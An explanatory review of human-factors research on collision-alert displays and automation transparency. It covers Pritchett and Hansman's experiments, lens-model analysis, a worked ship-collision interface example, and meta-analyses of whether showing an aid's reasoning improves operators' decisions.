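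After each reaction, the display went blank and the participant rated how certain they were and, if there had been an alert, whether it had come at the right time. The simulator then calculated how close the aircraft would have come to each other if the participant's aircraft had begun a climbing turn at the moment of the reaction. Pritchett and Hansman classed a reaction to a real threat as late if this distance was under 500 feet.

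The experiment used three displays: a plain traffic map, the same map with the fixed boundary drawn on it, and the same map with the MIT alert area instead. It also used three alert conditions: no alerts, alerts from the boundary, and alerts from the MIT rule. Each participant flew all four encounters in all nine combinations of display and alert condition.

| | Plain map | Boundary drawn | MIT area drawn |
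|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | Unaided judgement | Effect of the drawing alone | Effect of the drawing alone |
| Boundary alerts | Effect of the alert alone | Consonance | Dissonance |
| MIT alerts | Effect of the alert alone | Dissonance | Consonance |

Consonance means that the display shows the criterion that triggers the alert, so the participant can see the intruder reach the line as the alert sounds. In dissonance, the alert sounds before the intruder reaches the line on the display or after it has crossed. Pritchett and Hansman told participants to use their best judgement and did not require them to follow the alerts.

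For each comparison, Pritchett and Hansman report p, the probability of finding a difference at least that large by chance if the condition had no effect. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. They also mention several trends, with p between 0.05 and 0.10, which are weaker evidence.

Showing an alert criterion on the display changed when people reacted, even when there were no alerts. With the boundary drawn, they reacted significantly closer to when it would have triggered an alert than they did with the plain map (p < 0.01). Drawing the MIT area also brought their reactions closer to when the MIT rule would have triggered an alert (p < 0.05).

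These shifts were small. In the slow encounter, averaged over all the alert conditions, people reacted at a sideways distance of 1,240 feet with the plain map, 1,320 feet with the boundary drawn and 1,210 feet with the MIT area drawn. With the MIT drawing, they therefore let the intruder come 30 feet closer than with the plain map, whereas following the MIT rule exactly would have meant letting it come 280 feet closer. In the fast encounter, people reacted on average between eight and nine seconds before the collision with every display, though the MIT rule triggers at 12 seconds. Over the whole experiment, the MIT drawing had a significant effect on distance (p < 0.01), but its effect on time was only a trend.

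Alerts also changed people's timing. In the fast encounters, participants reacted significantly earlier when the alerts came from the MIT rule than when they came from the boundary. But they seem to have found the MIT alerts premature. They were significantly less certain of their decisions after an MIT alert than with no alerts. There were also trends towards waiting longer after MIT alerts than after boundary alerts, and towards rating the MIT alerts as too early. When asked afterwards how alerts had affected their decisions, six of the 12 participants said they had treated an alert as an additional consideration in marginal cases.

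The results on consonance were mixed. People reacted to MIT alerts most promptly when the display showed the MIT area, and departed from them most when it showed the boundary, but reactions varied so much that neither difference was significant. People kept significantly closer to boundary alerts when the display showed the boundary than when it showed the plain map (p < 0.01). Showing the MIT area also brought them significantly closer to boundary alerts (p < 0.05), even though that combination was dissonant. A match between display and alert would not explain this second effect. Perhaps any line on the display made people attend more closely to the traffic.

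Pritchett and Hansman state in the abstract of their symposium paper that consonance significantly improved agreement with automatic alerts. The evidence supports this for boundary alerts, which follow the rule people already favoured. For the MIT rule, the one that needed explaining, the experiment produced only a trend.

Participants also reacted too late to some threats and missed others with every display. In the fast collision encounter, late reactions were least common when people had both the MIT drawing and MIT alerts. But each person flew that encounter only once with each combination of display and alert, which gave 12 runs per combination, so a single late reaction changed the rate by about eight percentage points. The difference between displays was significant only with boundary alerts. Over all encounters, people correctly detected more collisions with the MIT area than with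 the plain map, but this was a trend and not a significant difference.

Pritchett and Hansman suggest that the encounters may have been unusually difficult, or that the task leaves little room for normal variation in people's reactions. They also doubt that the MIT area is the best thing to draw. The area changed size and shape every second as new data arrived, which could distract a pilot on final approach.

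### The 45-person experiment

For the follow-up, Pritchett recruited 45 people, who made 45 runs each. The displays and alert rules were the same, but each person used only one display, with 15 encounters under each alert condition. This reduced learning effects. In the earlier experiment, someone who had seen the MIT area could have remembered its rough shape when they went back to the plain map, which would have hidden part of the effect of drawing it.

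People reacted about five seconds after an alert on average, the same time that TCAS allows. In the fast encounter described above, a person who took five seconds to react would have seven seconds left after an MIT alert but only four after a boundary alert. The five seconds may include time people spent deciding whether they agreed with the alert, because Pritchett had again asked them to use their best judgement. To separate reaction time from decision time, a student was running a smaller experiment on the same simulator in which participants had to follow every alert exactly.

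Pritchett used analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between conditions by more than chance would explain. With this larger group, consonance and dissonance had significant effects. Reactions were closest to the MIT rule when MIT alerts came with the MIT drawing, and farthest from it when those alerts came with the boundary drawing. Pritchett concluded that designers should avoid showing familiar information that can contradict a more accurate but less intuitive alert.

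In most encounters, people's reactions were still significantly closer to the boundary than to the MIT rule. Matching the display to the alert also produced much closer agreement for the boundary than for the MIT rule. Drawing the boundary had few significant effects in itself. Pritchett had expected this because the boundary was roughly the rule people were already using.

Pritchett points out that the effect of the MIT drawing is hard to interpret. People tended to react after both rules would have triggered an alert, so anything that made them react sooner would also have brought their reactions closer to the MIT rule's alert time. Suppose the MIT rule would have triggered an alert 12 seconds before a collision, and someone reacts at seven seconds. If an extra shape on the display only makes them more attentive, so that they react at eight seconds, the gap shrinks from five seconds to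 four even though they have learned nothing about the rule. Pritchett notes that the decisions were earlier and safer whatever the cause. The cause still matters to a designer, because if the drawing only makes people more attentive, a simpler display might work as well.

The slow encounter in the 12-person experiment provides a partial check. With the plain map, people reacted about 21 seconds before the collision, earlier than the MIT rule would have triggered an alert. With the MIT area drawn, they waited about a second longer, which brought them closer to the rule. Greater alertness would not explain that delay. But people who had fully adopted the rule would have waited about four seconds longer.

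Pritchett and Vándor report in *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001) that consonance and dissonance can significantly affect how well people detect collisions and how closely they agree with alerts. The paper probably describes the same 45-person experiment as Vándor's master's thesis, so it may not be independent confirmation.

The paper also defines dissonance more broadly than in the 12-person experiment, where a dissonant display showed a rival alert criterion. Pritchett and Vándor call a display dissonant if it encourages people to judge the hazard on a different basis from the alerting system, even if it shows no criterion. The marked approach path in the first parallel-approach experiment would count as dissonant.

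### Measuring agreement with the lens model

Analysis of variance can show that a display changed people's average timing, but not what information they were using or whether they disagreed with the algorithm because they followed a different rule or applied its rule inconsistently. In *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, Bisantz and Pritchett (2003) instead used the lens model to reanalyse an earlier study of collision detection.

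The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe how people perceive things. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as tomorrow's temperature, from imperfect cues they can observe, such as today's temperature. They view the world through these cues as if through a lens. Their success is usually measured by the correlation between their judgements and the truth. In a 1955 study, for example, ten clinical psychologists judged the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the judgements and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

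Bisantz and Pritchett used a version called the n-system lens model, in which several judges work from the same cues. One judge can be a person and another an alerting algorithm, and the correlation then measures how far they agree with each other. On a parallel approach, the cues might include the intruder's sideways distance, speed and heading. The analyst fits a linear model to each judge, which is the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts that judge's decisions. The agreement between the two then splits into two parts:

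r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

The terms are as follows.

- r is the correlation between the person's judgements and the algorithm's over the same encounters.
- R₁ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the linear model of that person. It is high if the person weights the cues in the same way each time.
- R₂ is the corresponding figure for the algorithm.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear models. It equals 1 if the person and the algorithm give the cues the same relative weights.
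- C is the correlation between the parts of the judgements that the two linear models fail to predict. It is positive if, for example, the person and the algorithm both respond to a combination of cues that a weighted sum cannot capture.

The formula is a form of the lens model equation, which dates from 1964. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth collected its statistics for 259 different tasks from 78 papers.

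Suppose two people's judgments each correlate with an algorithm's at r = 0.50. One person weights the cues almost exactly as the algorithm does but applies those weights inconsistently. The other is very consistent but uses different weights.

| | Erratic person | Consistent person |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ (person) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| R₂ (algorithm) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| G | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
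| G·R₁·R₂ | 0.456 | 0.484 |
| C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²) | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| r | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose that explaining the algorithm's rule gives both people exactly the right weights, raising G to 1, and changes nothing else. The consistent person's agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.78, but the erratic person's rises only to 0.53. The erratic person already knew the rule and needs help applying it, perhaps a drawn boundary so that they don't have to estimate distances, or a lighter workload. This difference between the two people would not show up in an analysis of r alone.

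Research summaries in the Brunswik Society's newsletter (2000) describe people who differed in how consistently they made judgments and others who differed in how well they knew the task. In Strauss's study of a simulated submarine-detection task, the best and worst performers had similar knowledge of the task, but the best read and combined the cues more consistently. Nam asked people to choose repairs for cracked road surfaces. Overconfident participants had a lower G, a measure of task knowledge, than the others but were about as consistent.

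Strauss also used a form of the lens model to test a display that made cues easier to read. People read the cues more accurately but gave them too much weight and the base rate too little. The model helped explain why the display had a mixed effect on their overall awareness of the situation.

In their reanalysis, Bisantz and Pritchett found the same main effects as the analysis of variance had. They also identified what the analysis of variance had not, including which information people relied on, how the displays changed their judgements, and how those judgements were like and unlike the output of several candidate algorithms. Bisantz and Pritchett argue that designers could use the method to predict when people will disagree with an alerting system, and so may not rely on it.

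The lens model has weaknesses when the judge is an alerting algorithm. TCAS divides distance by closing speed, and the MIT rule uses a table, so a weighted sum of cues may describe either poorly. A low R₁ is also ambiguous, because the person may be erratic or may be consistently applying a rule that is not a weighted sum. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when a judge does not just add the cues together, it can be difficult or impossible to say how much each one matters. A constant delay also does not lower a correlation. If the judgements are reaction times, someone who always reacts five seconds after the algorithm has a correlation of 1 with it but might still collide on a parallel approach.

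### From best judgement to following a command

The 12-person and 45-person experiments establish that drawing an alert criterion can change when people decide a manoeuvre is necessary, but not that it would make pilots follow a command more promptly, because participants did not have to follow one. Asking them for their best judgement was a sensible way to expose disagreement, but an airline pilot has a duty to follow a TCAS command.

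Because of that duty, an explanation may have less effect on what crews do. In the same Brunswik Society newsletter, Mosier, Keyes and Bernhard describe a search of aviation incident reports from 1994 to 1998. Most of the conflicts they found between sources of information were about traffic, where TCAS conflicted with a controller or with what the crew could see. When TCAS commanded evasive action, crews typically took it, even if what they could see suggested that it was unnecessary. Crews who file reports may not be typical, and the European radar data show much weaker compliance. But Pritchett and Fleming later found that changes to the traffic display did not significantly affect compliance with TCAS, which also suggests that the effect of drawing the criterion on a display may not extend to commands.

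The 12-person experiment tested only part of conformance. Participants pressed a button and the simulator calculated the escape, so they could not fly the manoeuvre badly or choose a different one, as the airline pilots had in the first experiment. The MIT rule also assumes a climbing turn away from the intruder, the escape people already favoured, which removed a likely source of disagreement.

The setting was artificial in other ways. The neighbouring aircraft strayed on every run, so participants expected trouble, whereas a real pilot may never see such an intrusion. Participants also soon realised that there was no penalty for delay when the intruder was going to miss, and they often waited until it had passed before reporting that no manoeuvre was necessary.

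The absence of airline pilots may matter less for timing than one would expect, since pilots and non-pilots performed about equally well in the second experiment. It matters more for trust, because airline pilots have training and years of experience with real alerts, including false alarms, and a drawn criterion might reassure them either more or less than it would a student. In the later *Improving pilot understanding of TCAS through the traffic situation display*, Cleveland set out to build a realistic air traffic environment for testing displays.

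Reaction times also leave it unclear whether people understood the criterion. A participant might react at the right moment only because the intruder's symbol had touched a line. The Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002* (2002) describes a more direct test of understanding that Bass developed. People first learn to judge air traffic conflicts without help. They then make a judgement, see the automation's judgement and revise their own. Finally, they make further judgements and predict what the automation would decide in each case. In the first trial, there was a trend for people who judged conflicts better to predict the automation better too. They also tended to think their own judgements were closer to the automation's than they were.

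Bass and Pritchett, in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, also varied whether the display gave information about the automation's judgement strategy. This information affected how much people's initial judgements conflicted with the automation's, and how far they compromised after seeing its answer.

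## What can an explanation interface show, and how is each part built?

Pritchett and Hansman set two objectives for a display that supports informed conformance. To prevent disagreement, it should show the information the alerting algorithm calculates about the hazard, such as a predicted miss distance. To help operators resolve any disagreement that remains, it should also show the thresholds and goals the algorithm applies to this information.

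Raw data meets neither objective. A pilot who can see another aircraft's position, speed and heading has most of the algorithm's inputs, but would have to do its calculations mentally and guess the alert threshold. In the parallel-approach experiments, traffic displays that showed more data but left out the alerting rule did not help.

Both objectives also apply to the choice of manoeuvre. Pritchett and Hansman think a pilot may find it too hard to calculate the result of each option, but may be well suited to making or overseeing the final choice. A display could therefore show the predicted results and the goal behind the choice.

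An invented ship-collision scenario shows what a designer could add to an alert, piece by piece. A cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). A second ship, 2.8 miles to the east and 3.2 miles to the north, is heading west at the same speed. An alarm sounds on the cargo ship's bridge, and the display reads "Collision risk. Turn 30° to starboard" (to the right). The navigator knows what to do but not which ship the alert concerns. Under U.S. Department of Transportation guidance (2013), cockpit messages should include at least a general heading, such as FUEL, and the specific subsystem or location.

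### Raw readings and the predicted hazard

The simplest addition is the system's raw inputs, such as "Ship 4.3 miles away, bearing 041°, course 270°, speed 12 knots." The system already has these figures from filtering its sensor readings, and a radar screen can show them as a symbol with a line pointing along the ship's course. The figures let the navigator check that the system is tracking the ship visible from the bridge.

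The display can also mark how reliable each input is. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheduling aid that coloured its information sources green, yellow or red. A source might turn yellow because its data was old or because weather had affected a sensor.

To predict the hazard, the system has to work out how close the ships will come and when. Let r be the other ship's position relative to the cargo ship, and v its relative velocity, with the eastward part first:

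r = (2.8, 3.2) miles

v = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12) knots

time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|² = 72 / 288 hours = 15 minutes

In 15 minutes the relative position changes by three miles along each axis, to (−0.2, 0.2), about 0.28 miles away. The display now adds "Closest pass 0.3 miles, in 15 minutes" and marks the place on the radar. This is the processed information in the first of Pritchett and Hansman's objectives. A navigator could calculate it from the raw readings, but not immediately.

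### The threshold and the margin

Suppose the system raises an alert when it predicts a pass closer than 0.5 miles within the next 15 minutes. The radar can draw the 0.5-mile limit as a ring around the cargo ship and the predicted pass as a dot inside it, and the text can add "0.2 miles inside the limit". The navigator can then tell that the distance is not marginal, and that the alert came when it did because the time to the pass had just fallen to 15 minutes.

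Computing the margin takes only a subtraction, but the result must be in units the operator understands. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed fuel display for uninhabited vehicles in which a grid of blocks represents a full tank and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle should refuel. When the operator considers a new plan, the blocks it would use light up, and any below the line turn red, so the operator can see whether the plan breaks the limit and by how much. A learned model's score has no natural equivalent of the ring or fuel line, so designers turn to methods such as feature attribution.

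A margin also means more when the operator can compare it with something. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing current data against past values, expected values and related measurements. Its example is a marathon runner in hospital whose low resting heart rate keeps setting off the alarm. If the display also shows the runner's normal rate, staff can see that the threshold is wrong for this patient. On the ship, a small graph could show whether the predicted passing distance has been steady at 0.3 miles for ten minutes or has just dropped from two miles because the other ship turned.

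### How likely the alert is to be correct

A predicted pass well inside the limit can still be wrong, because the other ship may turn. To estimate the probability that the alert is correct, the system could simulate many possible futures. It would vary the other ship's speed and course within sensor error, and make it turn or slow down as often as ships in those waters do. If the ships pass within half a mile in 700 of 1,000 simulations, the display can add "About 7 in 10 alerts like this are correct".

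That figure is harder to check than to calculate, because crews usually manoeuvre after an alert and records seldom show how close the ships would have come otherwise. The wording also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but looks like a fivefold increase when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. They cite conflicting evidence on whether people reason better with frequencies such as "7 in 10".

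A likelihood alarm sorts alerts into grades instead of showing numbers. The usual version adds a second threshold above the first and gives a yellow warning if the reading falls between the two, or a red one if it exceeds both. Red alerts then have a higher positive predictive value than a single undivided alert would, and yellow alerts have a lower one.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four stages, counting the green "all clear" as a stage. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students ordered chemicals, which involved subtracting three-digit numbers, while an alarm checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30 of them faulty. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it.

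All three alarms were equally sensitive and had the same lowest threshold, so each raised 68 alerts. The students practised with their alarm and then learned the true share of correct alerts for each colour.

| Alarm | Colour | Alerts | Correct | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
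| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with the two-stage alarm ignored almost half of its alerts but had no way to tell which ones to ignore. Those with graded alarms repaired every container with a red alert and mostly ignored the yellow ones. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly.

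The table gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Within each colour the students could only guess, so their responses imply about 35 wrong decisions with the two-stage alarm, 22 with the three-stage one and 18 with the four-stage one. The experiment penalised both kinds of error equally, so the best policy was to repair only when an alert was more likely than not to be correct, which would have produced about 17 errors with either the three-stage or the four-stage alarm. The fourth stage therefore seems to have helped people get closer to the best possible score without improving that score.

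On a ship, missing a real hazard is far more harmful than making an unnecessary turn, so even an alert that is right 18% of the time may deserve a response. Showing that alert as a yellow light could encourage the crew to ignore it. In the experiment, students with the three-stage alarm ignored about 40 yellow alerts, of which about 12 would have been real faults.

Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation for the success of the four-stage alarm. The students may have treated yellow as green, in effect using the system as a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold. If so, raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm might work as well. Grading does not always help. In their cockpit traffic experiment, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one.

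### The recommended action and the alternatives

The imaginary display still does not show why the navigator should turn to starboard. The system chooses a manoeuvre by recalculating the closest approach for each option, using the velocity the cargo ship would have after that manoeuvre. For simplicity, the results below assume that the ship can turn or slow down instantly.

| Manoeuvre | Closest pass | How the ships pass |
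|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.3 miles | Other ship crosses just ahead |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.4 miles | Cargo ship passes behind |
| Turn 30° to port | 0.8 miles | Cargo ship crosses ahead |
| Slow to 9 knots | 0.9 miles | Cargo ship passes behind |

The threshold alone does not explain the choice, because three of the four options keep the ships more than half a mile apart. The navigator also needs to know the system's goal, which here is to leave as much room as possible while following the international collision rules. When two ships under power are crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of it. The display could add "You must give way. Turning to starboard takes you 1.4 miles clear, behind the other ship."

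The most useful alternative to show is the one the operator would otherwise have chosen. A navigator about to turn to port learns little from being told that a starboard turn is safe, but would probably reconsider after reading "Port turn rejected: crosses ahead". Designers can find out which alternatives people favour by having them choose without the aid, as Pritchett and Hansman did with escape manoeuvres.

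A good drawing can explain a choice without a list. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, an operator must choose which of several uninhabited vehicles to send to a target. Larger icons mark the vehicles that could arrive sooner, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the planner didn't choose the nearest vehicle can see at once that it lacks the right equipment.

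### What the system does not know

Some uncertainty comes from measurement. If the estimate of the other ship's speed could be wrong by up to one knot either way, the closest pass could be from 0.1 to 0.45 miles. The radar can show this range as a band around the predicted path. The whole range is under the half-mile limit, so a speed error of this size could not by itself make the alert false.

The bigger uncertainty is what the other ship will do. The prediction assumes it will hold its course, but if it immediately turned 20 degrees to its right, the ships would pass a mile apart. The display should state that assumption so that a navigator who knows of a planned turn can allow for it: "Assumes the other ship holds its course. No information about its plans." To do this, the designers have to list the algorithm's assumptions and have the system check which ones matter in the current case.

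Chen and colleagues give a military example, a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Before crossing an area, the robot needs information about where it would be protected from enemy fire. If it can't get that information because of the terrain or its data, it has to tell the soldiers what is missing.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the research on how to show uncertainty is far from clear. They suggest considering ranges instead of single probabilities, and graphics when people have to compare degrees of uncertainty. They cite an air traffic experiment in which drawing the uncertainty in speed and heading worked better than giving the automation's estimated probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path to the drawing did not significantly improve accuracy.

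They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss. That advice is hard to apply to a collision alert, which is meant to warn of a possible loss.

Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust, including disagreement between sources and missing information. They warn that the icon would take a long time to learn, and that an operator could confuse two icons that differed in only one detail.

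### Dividing the contents into layers

A display with all these additions would be crowded. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, divide its contents into three levels in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. They use "agent" to mean a robot or program that makes and carries out plans. The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

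| Level | Question | Imaginary ship alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | What is the system trying to do? | Keep clear of the other ship by turning 30° to starboard |
| 2. Reasoning | Why? | The cargo ship must give way, and a port turn would cross ahead |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What should the operator expect? | A pass 1.4 miles apart, if the other ship holds its course |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say an operator does not always need all three levels of transparency. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen, though some tended towards passive decision-making.

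The boundaries between levels are not always clear. The predicted 0.3-mile pass belongs at Level 2 as a reason for the turn, but it is also a projection, which suggests Level 3. Chen and colleagues place the likelihood of success at Level 3. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) treats the automation's confidence separately, because a probability gives no insight into how the system works.

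That experiment shows how designers turn the model into a display. A decision aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. The basic version, roughly Level 1, showed how the aid weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller version added the environmental factors the aid had considered, such as rain, and their projected effect on each plan. Because the fuller version added Levels 2 and 3 together, comparing the two versions cannot separate the effects of those levels.

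*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, sorts the information an interface for autonomous ships can show by the stage at which the system uses or produces it. The work started from an earlier analysis of the supervisor's task, which listed the information a person would need to oversee a collision-avoidance system but not how much of it to show or when. Showing everything would probably overload the supervisor.

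They therefore sorted the list into information acquisition, information analysis and decision selection. The fourth stage of their model, action implementation, only carries out the decision, so it has no reasoning to explain. The four stages correspond closely to Pritchett and Hansman's sub-functions of alerting.

The display presents these stages in reverse. van de Merwe and colleagues argue that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it reached its decision. They drew three versions of a radar screen to illustrate this:

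- The decision-only version shows the ship's planned track in six-minute steps, a label indicating that it intends to give way, and its current and next actions, including a 12-degree turn to starboard.
- The version with analysis marks the ship on a collision course in red and another that matters during the manoeuvre in orange. It also labels the type of encounter, shows where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre, and lists what the system considered in choosing a safe speed.
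- The full version puts a green circle around every ship the system has detected, with its type, and adds the status of the sensors.

Two experienced navigators then reviewed a sample of five traffic situations and described aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one, not how they would resolve it themselves. This let the researchers check whether the display conveyed the system's planned actions. The researchers incorporated the navigators' comments into the final version.

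Showing the decision first suits a supervisor whose ship will turn by itself unless someone intervenes. The navigator in the imaginary example has to decide whether to turn at all, and may want to see the predicted pass first. The number of layers people can use also depends on the time available.

### Cockpit alerts with supporting evidence

Cockpits have several alerting systems, each with its own rules and displays. *Design and Evaluation of an Integrated Avionics Alerting System* (Dorneich, Ververs and Good, 2001) quotes a pilot's report of a departure from LaGuardia during which the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) commanded a descent in cloud. The crew obeyed and came out of the cloud at 900 feet, where the ground-proximity system warned that they were too low. For a while both alerts sounded at once. The pilot climbed, judging a possible collision with an aircraft better than a certain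 one with the ground. Explaining either alert on its own would not have told the crew which one to follow.

Dorneich and colleagues at Honeywell Laboratories designed a system that resolves such conflicts before presenting alerts to the crew. If the crew must respond within 60 seconds, a voice names the hazard and gives a command, and an arrow on the main flight instrument shows which way to fly. Messages about all hazards, including possible ones more than ten minutes away, appear below a map of traffic, terrain and weather. When the pilot selects a message that has a matching graphic, the map draws a box around the hazard, changing scale if needed to show it.

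Nine pilots tried a prototype in six simulated scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the response arrows 6.5 for being useful and intuitive, and the map and message display 5.3 for being easy to understand. But they found the messages too long and the text too small, and a couple said they had relied on the symbols and commands during the most urgent alerts. Pilots also wanted to know how far or how fast to climb, and wanted earlier notice of the likely response to a developing hazard.

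Dorneich and colleagues then shortened the messages and moved the details to a panel that opens when the pilot selects a message. For a terrain alert, the panel gives the height of the terrain, a time and a recommended climb to 18,000 feet. They also added a side view of the terrain along the route, although most of the pilots had thought it unnecessary.

*Integrating Critical Information on Flight Deck Displays* (Ververs, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up with 12 pilots, compared a map that could overlay traffic, terrain and weather with a map that showed only one of these at a time. With the overlaid map, pilots pressed an average of 12.2 buttons per scenario instead of 17.6 and rated their workload lower. They also took 1.3 seconds longer to silence the alert, possibly because they looked at the map first. Pilots performed equally well with both maps when there was only one alert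 and they did not have to combine information.

The two studies suggest that pilots can gather the evidence for an alert with less effort when it is all on one map. Neither compared alerts with and without that evidence, so they do not show whether it makes pilots more likely to follow a correct alert. As the two papers describe the display, a pilot could see the mountain and the recommended climb, but not the alert criterion, which is how close the aircraft had to come before the system would raise an alert.

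## Do operators decide better when they see the reasoning?

Two statistical reviews from 2023 reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens pooled many experiments on automation transparency and found that transparency made people's decisions more accurate. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, in doctoral research at the University of Toronto, pooled a smaller set and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Much of the evidence comes from studies of decision aids, which recommend a choice that the operator may accept or reject.

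An explanation could separately affect the accuracy and speed of people's decisions, their workload, their trust in the aid, and their understanding. Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate how hard they had to work, and trust with a questionnaire. They mostly test understanding as situation awareness. A display that makes people trust an aid more may not help them catch its mistakes, and one that does help them catch mistakes may slow them down.

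### Why the two reviews disagree

A meta-analysis converts the result of each experiment to a common scale and averages them. Rajabiyazdi used Cohen's d:

d = (average with transparency − average without it) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with transparency does better than 58% of people without it when d is 0.2, and better than 79% when d is 0.8.

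The size of the effect Sargent and colleagues found on accuracy is unclear. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, call it large in their introduction and small to medium in their discussion. They also report a medium effect on speed, better situation awareness, and greater dependence on the automation, which is an improvement only when the automation is right.

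Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, notes that Sargent and colleagues reviewed 81 studies without specifying a basis for comparing them. According to Pharmer and colleagues, transparency in the review covered several different things, including displays of raw data, ratings of the automation's confidence, and instructions about how its algorithm works.

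Rajabiyazdi was stricter, accepting only randomised experiments in which people faced some uncertainty and vulnerability and the transparent version disclosed information about the automation itself. This left 46 experiments, of which 30 measured task performance, 38 trust, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness. She then separated experiments that added one type of information to a display from those that added two or more, so an experiment that added both the automation's reasons and its predictions would not be averaged with one that added only its reasons. Some experimenters had also not reported their data in a usable form.

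Based on one analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi states in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that one cannot conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

An invented example shows how much the number of studies matters. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Each study gets the weight

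w = 1 / (v + τ²),

where v is the uncertainty in that study's own result and τ² is the variance of the true effects. Suppose each experiment has about 50 participants, so that v is about 0.08, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, so that τ² is 0.16. Suppose also that the average effect is 0.25.

| | 10 studies | 81 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average effect | −0.05 to 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
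| 95% prediction interval for a new study's true effect | −0.7 to 1.2 | −0.6 to 1.1 |

The average effect is the same with ten studies as with 81, but only with 81 does the confidence interval exclude zero, allowing a reviewer to conclude that transparency helps on average. A designer who is adding an explanation to a new system needs the prediction interval, which hardly narrows as studies accumulate because the true effects differ. In this example, a new explanation could plausibly do a lot of good or a fair amount of harm, however many studies there are.

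The two reviews may therefore be compatible, because transparency could help on average across many kinds of display and task but still be unreliable in any particular one. Rajabiyazdi similarly found little evidence that transparency is "a generalizable principle". Her analysis had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or publication bias. If journals were more likely to print positive results, transparency would look better than it is.

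Rajabiyazdi also ran her own experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge whether a part of a hydraulic system needed replacing. The aid showed how much weight it had given to each input, the decision rules it had applied, or both. She found no evidence that showing this reasoning improved the students' decisions about when to rely on the aid or their success at the task, or that it changed their trust or workload. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

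An earlier review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, was more encouraging. It describes studies in which greater transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. Several of its examples involved controlling uninhabited vehicles, which has since become the most thoroughly studied task in the field.

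### Choosing between two vehicles

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and others at the University of Western Australia have run experiments in which students choose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of a decision aid. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and lower scores are better. The mission determines how much each score matters, and rain or other conditions on a vehicle's route can change its scores. In most of the experiments, the aid is wrong about one time in five.

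Suppose that travel time matters most and the vehicles are otherwise equal. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 20 and Vehicle 2 has 23, but rain on Vehicle 1's route adds 5, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice, with 23 against 25. The aid leaves out the rain and recommends Vehicle 1. On the basic display, the student has to notice the rain on the map and add the 5. The fuller display has a bar for each vehicle's travel time, with a symbol above it for every factor the aid included. Vehicle 1's bar shows 20 and has no rain symbol, so an attentive student can see that the aid left out the rain.

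This is close to an ideal case for explanation because the display shows the aid's reasoning and everything needed to check it is on the same screen. By contrast, a pilot who sees that an alert depends on the other aircraft's heading often has no better source for that heading.

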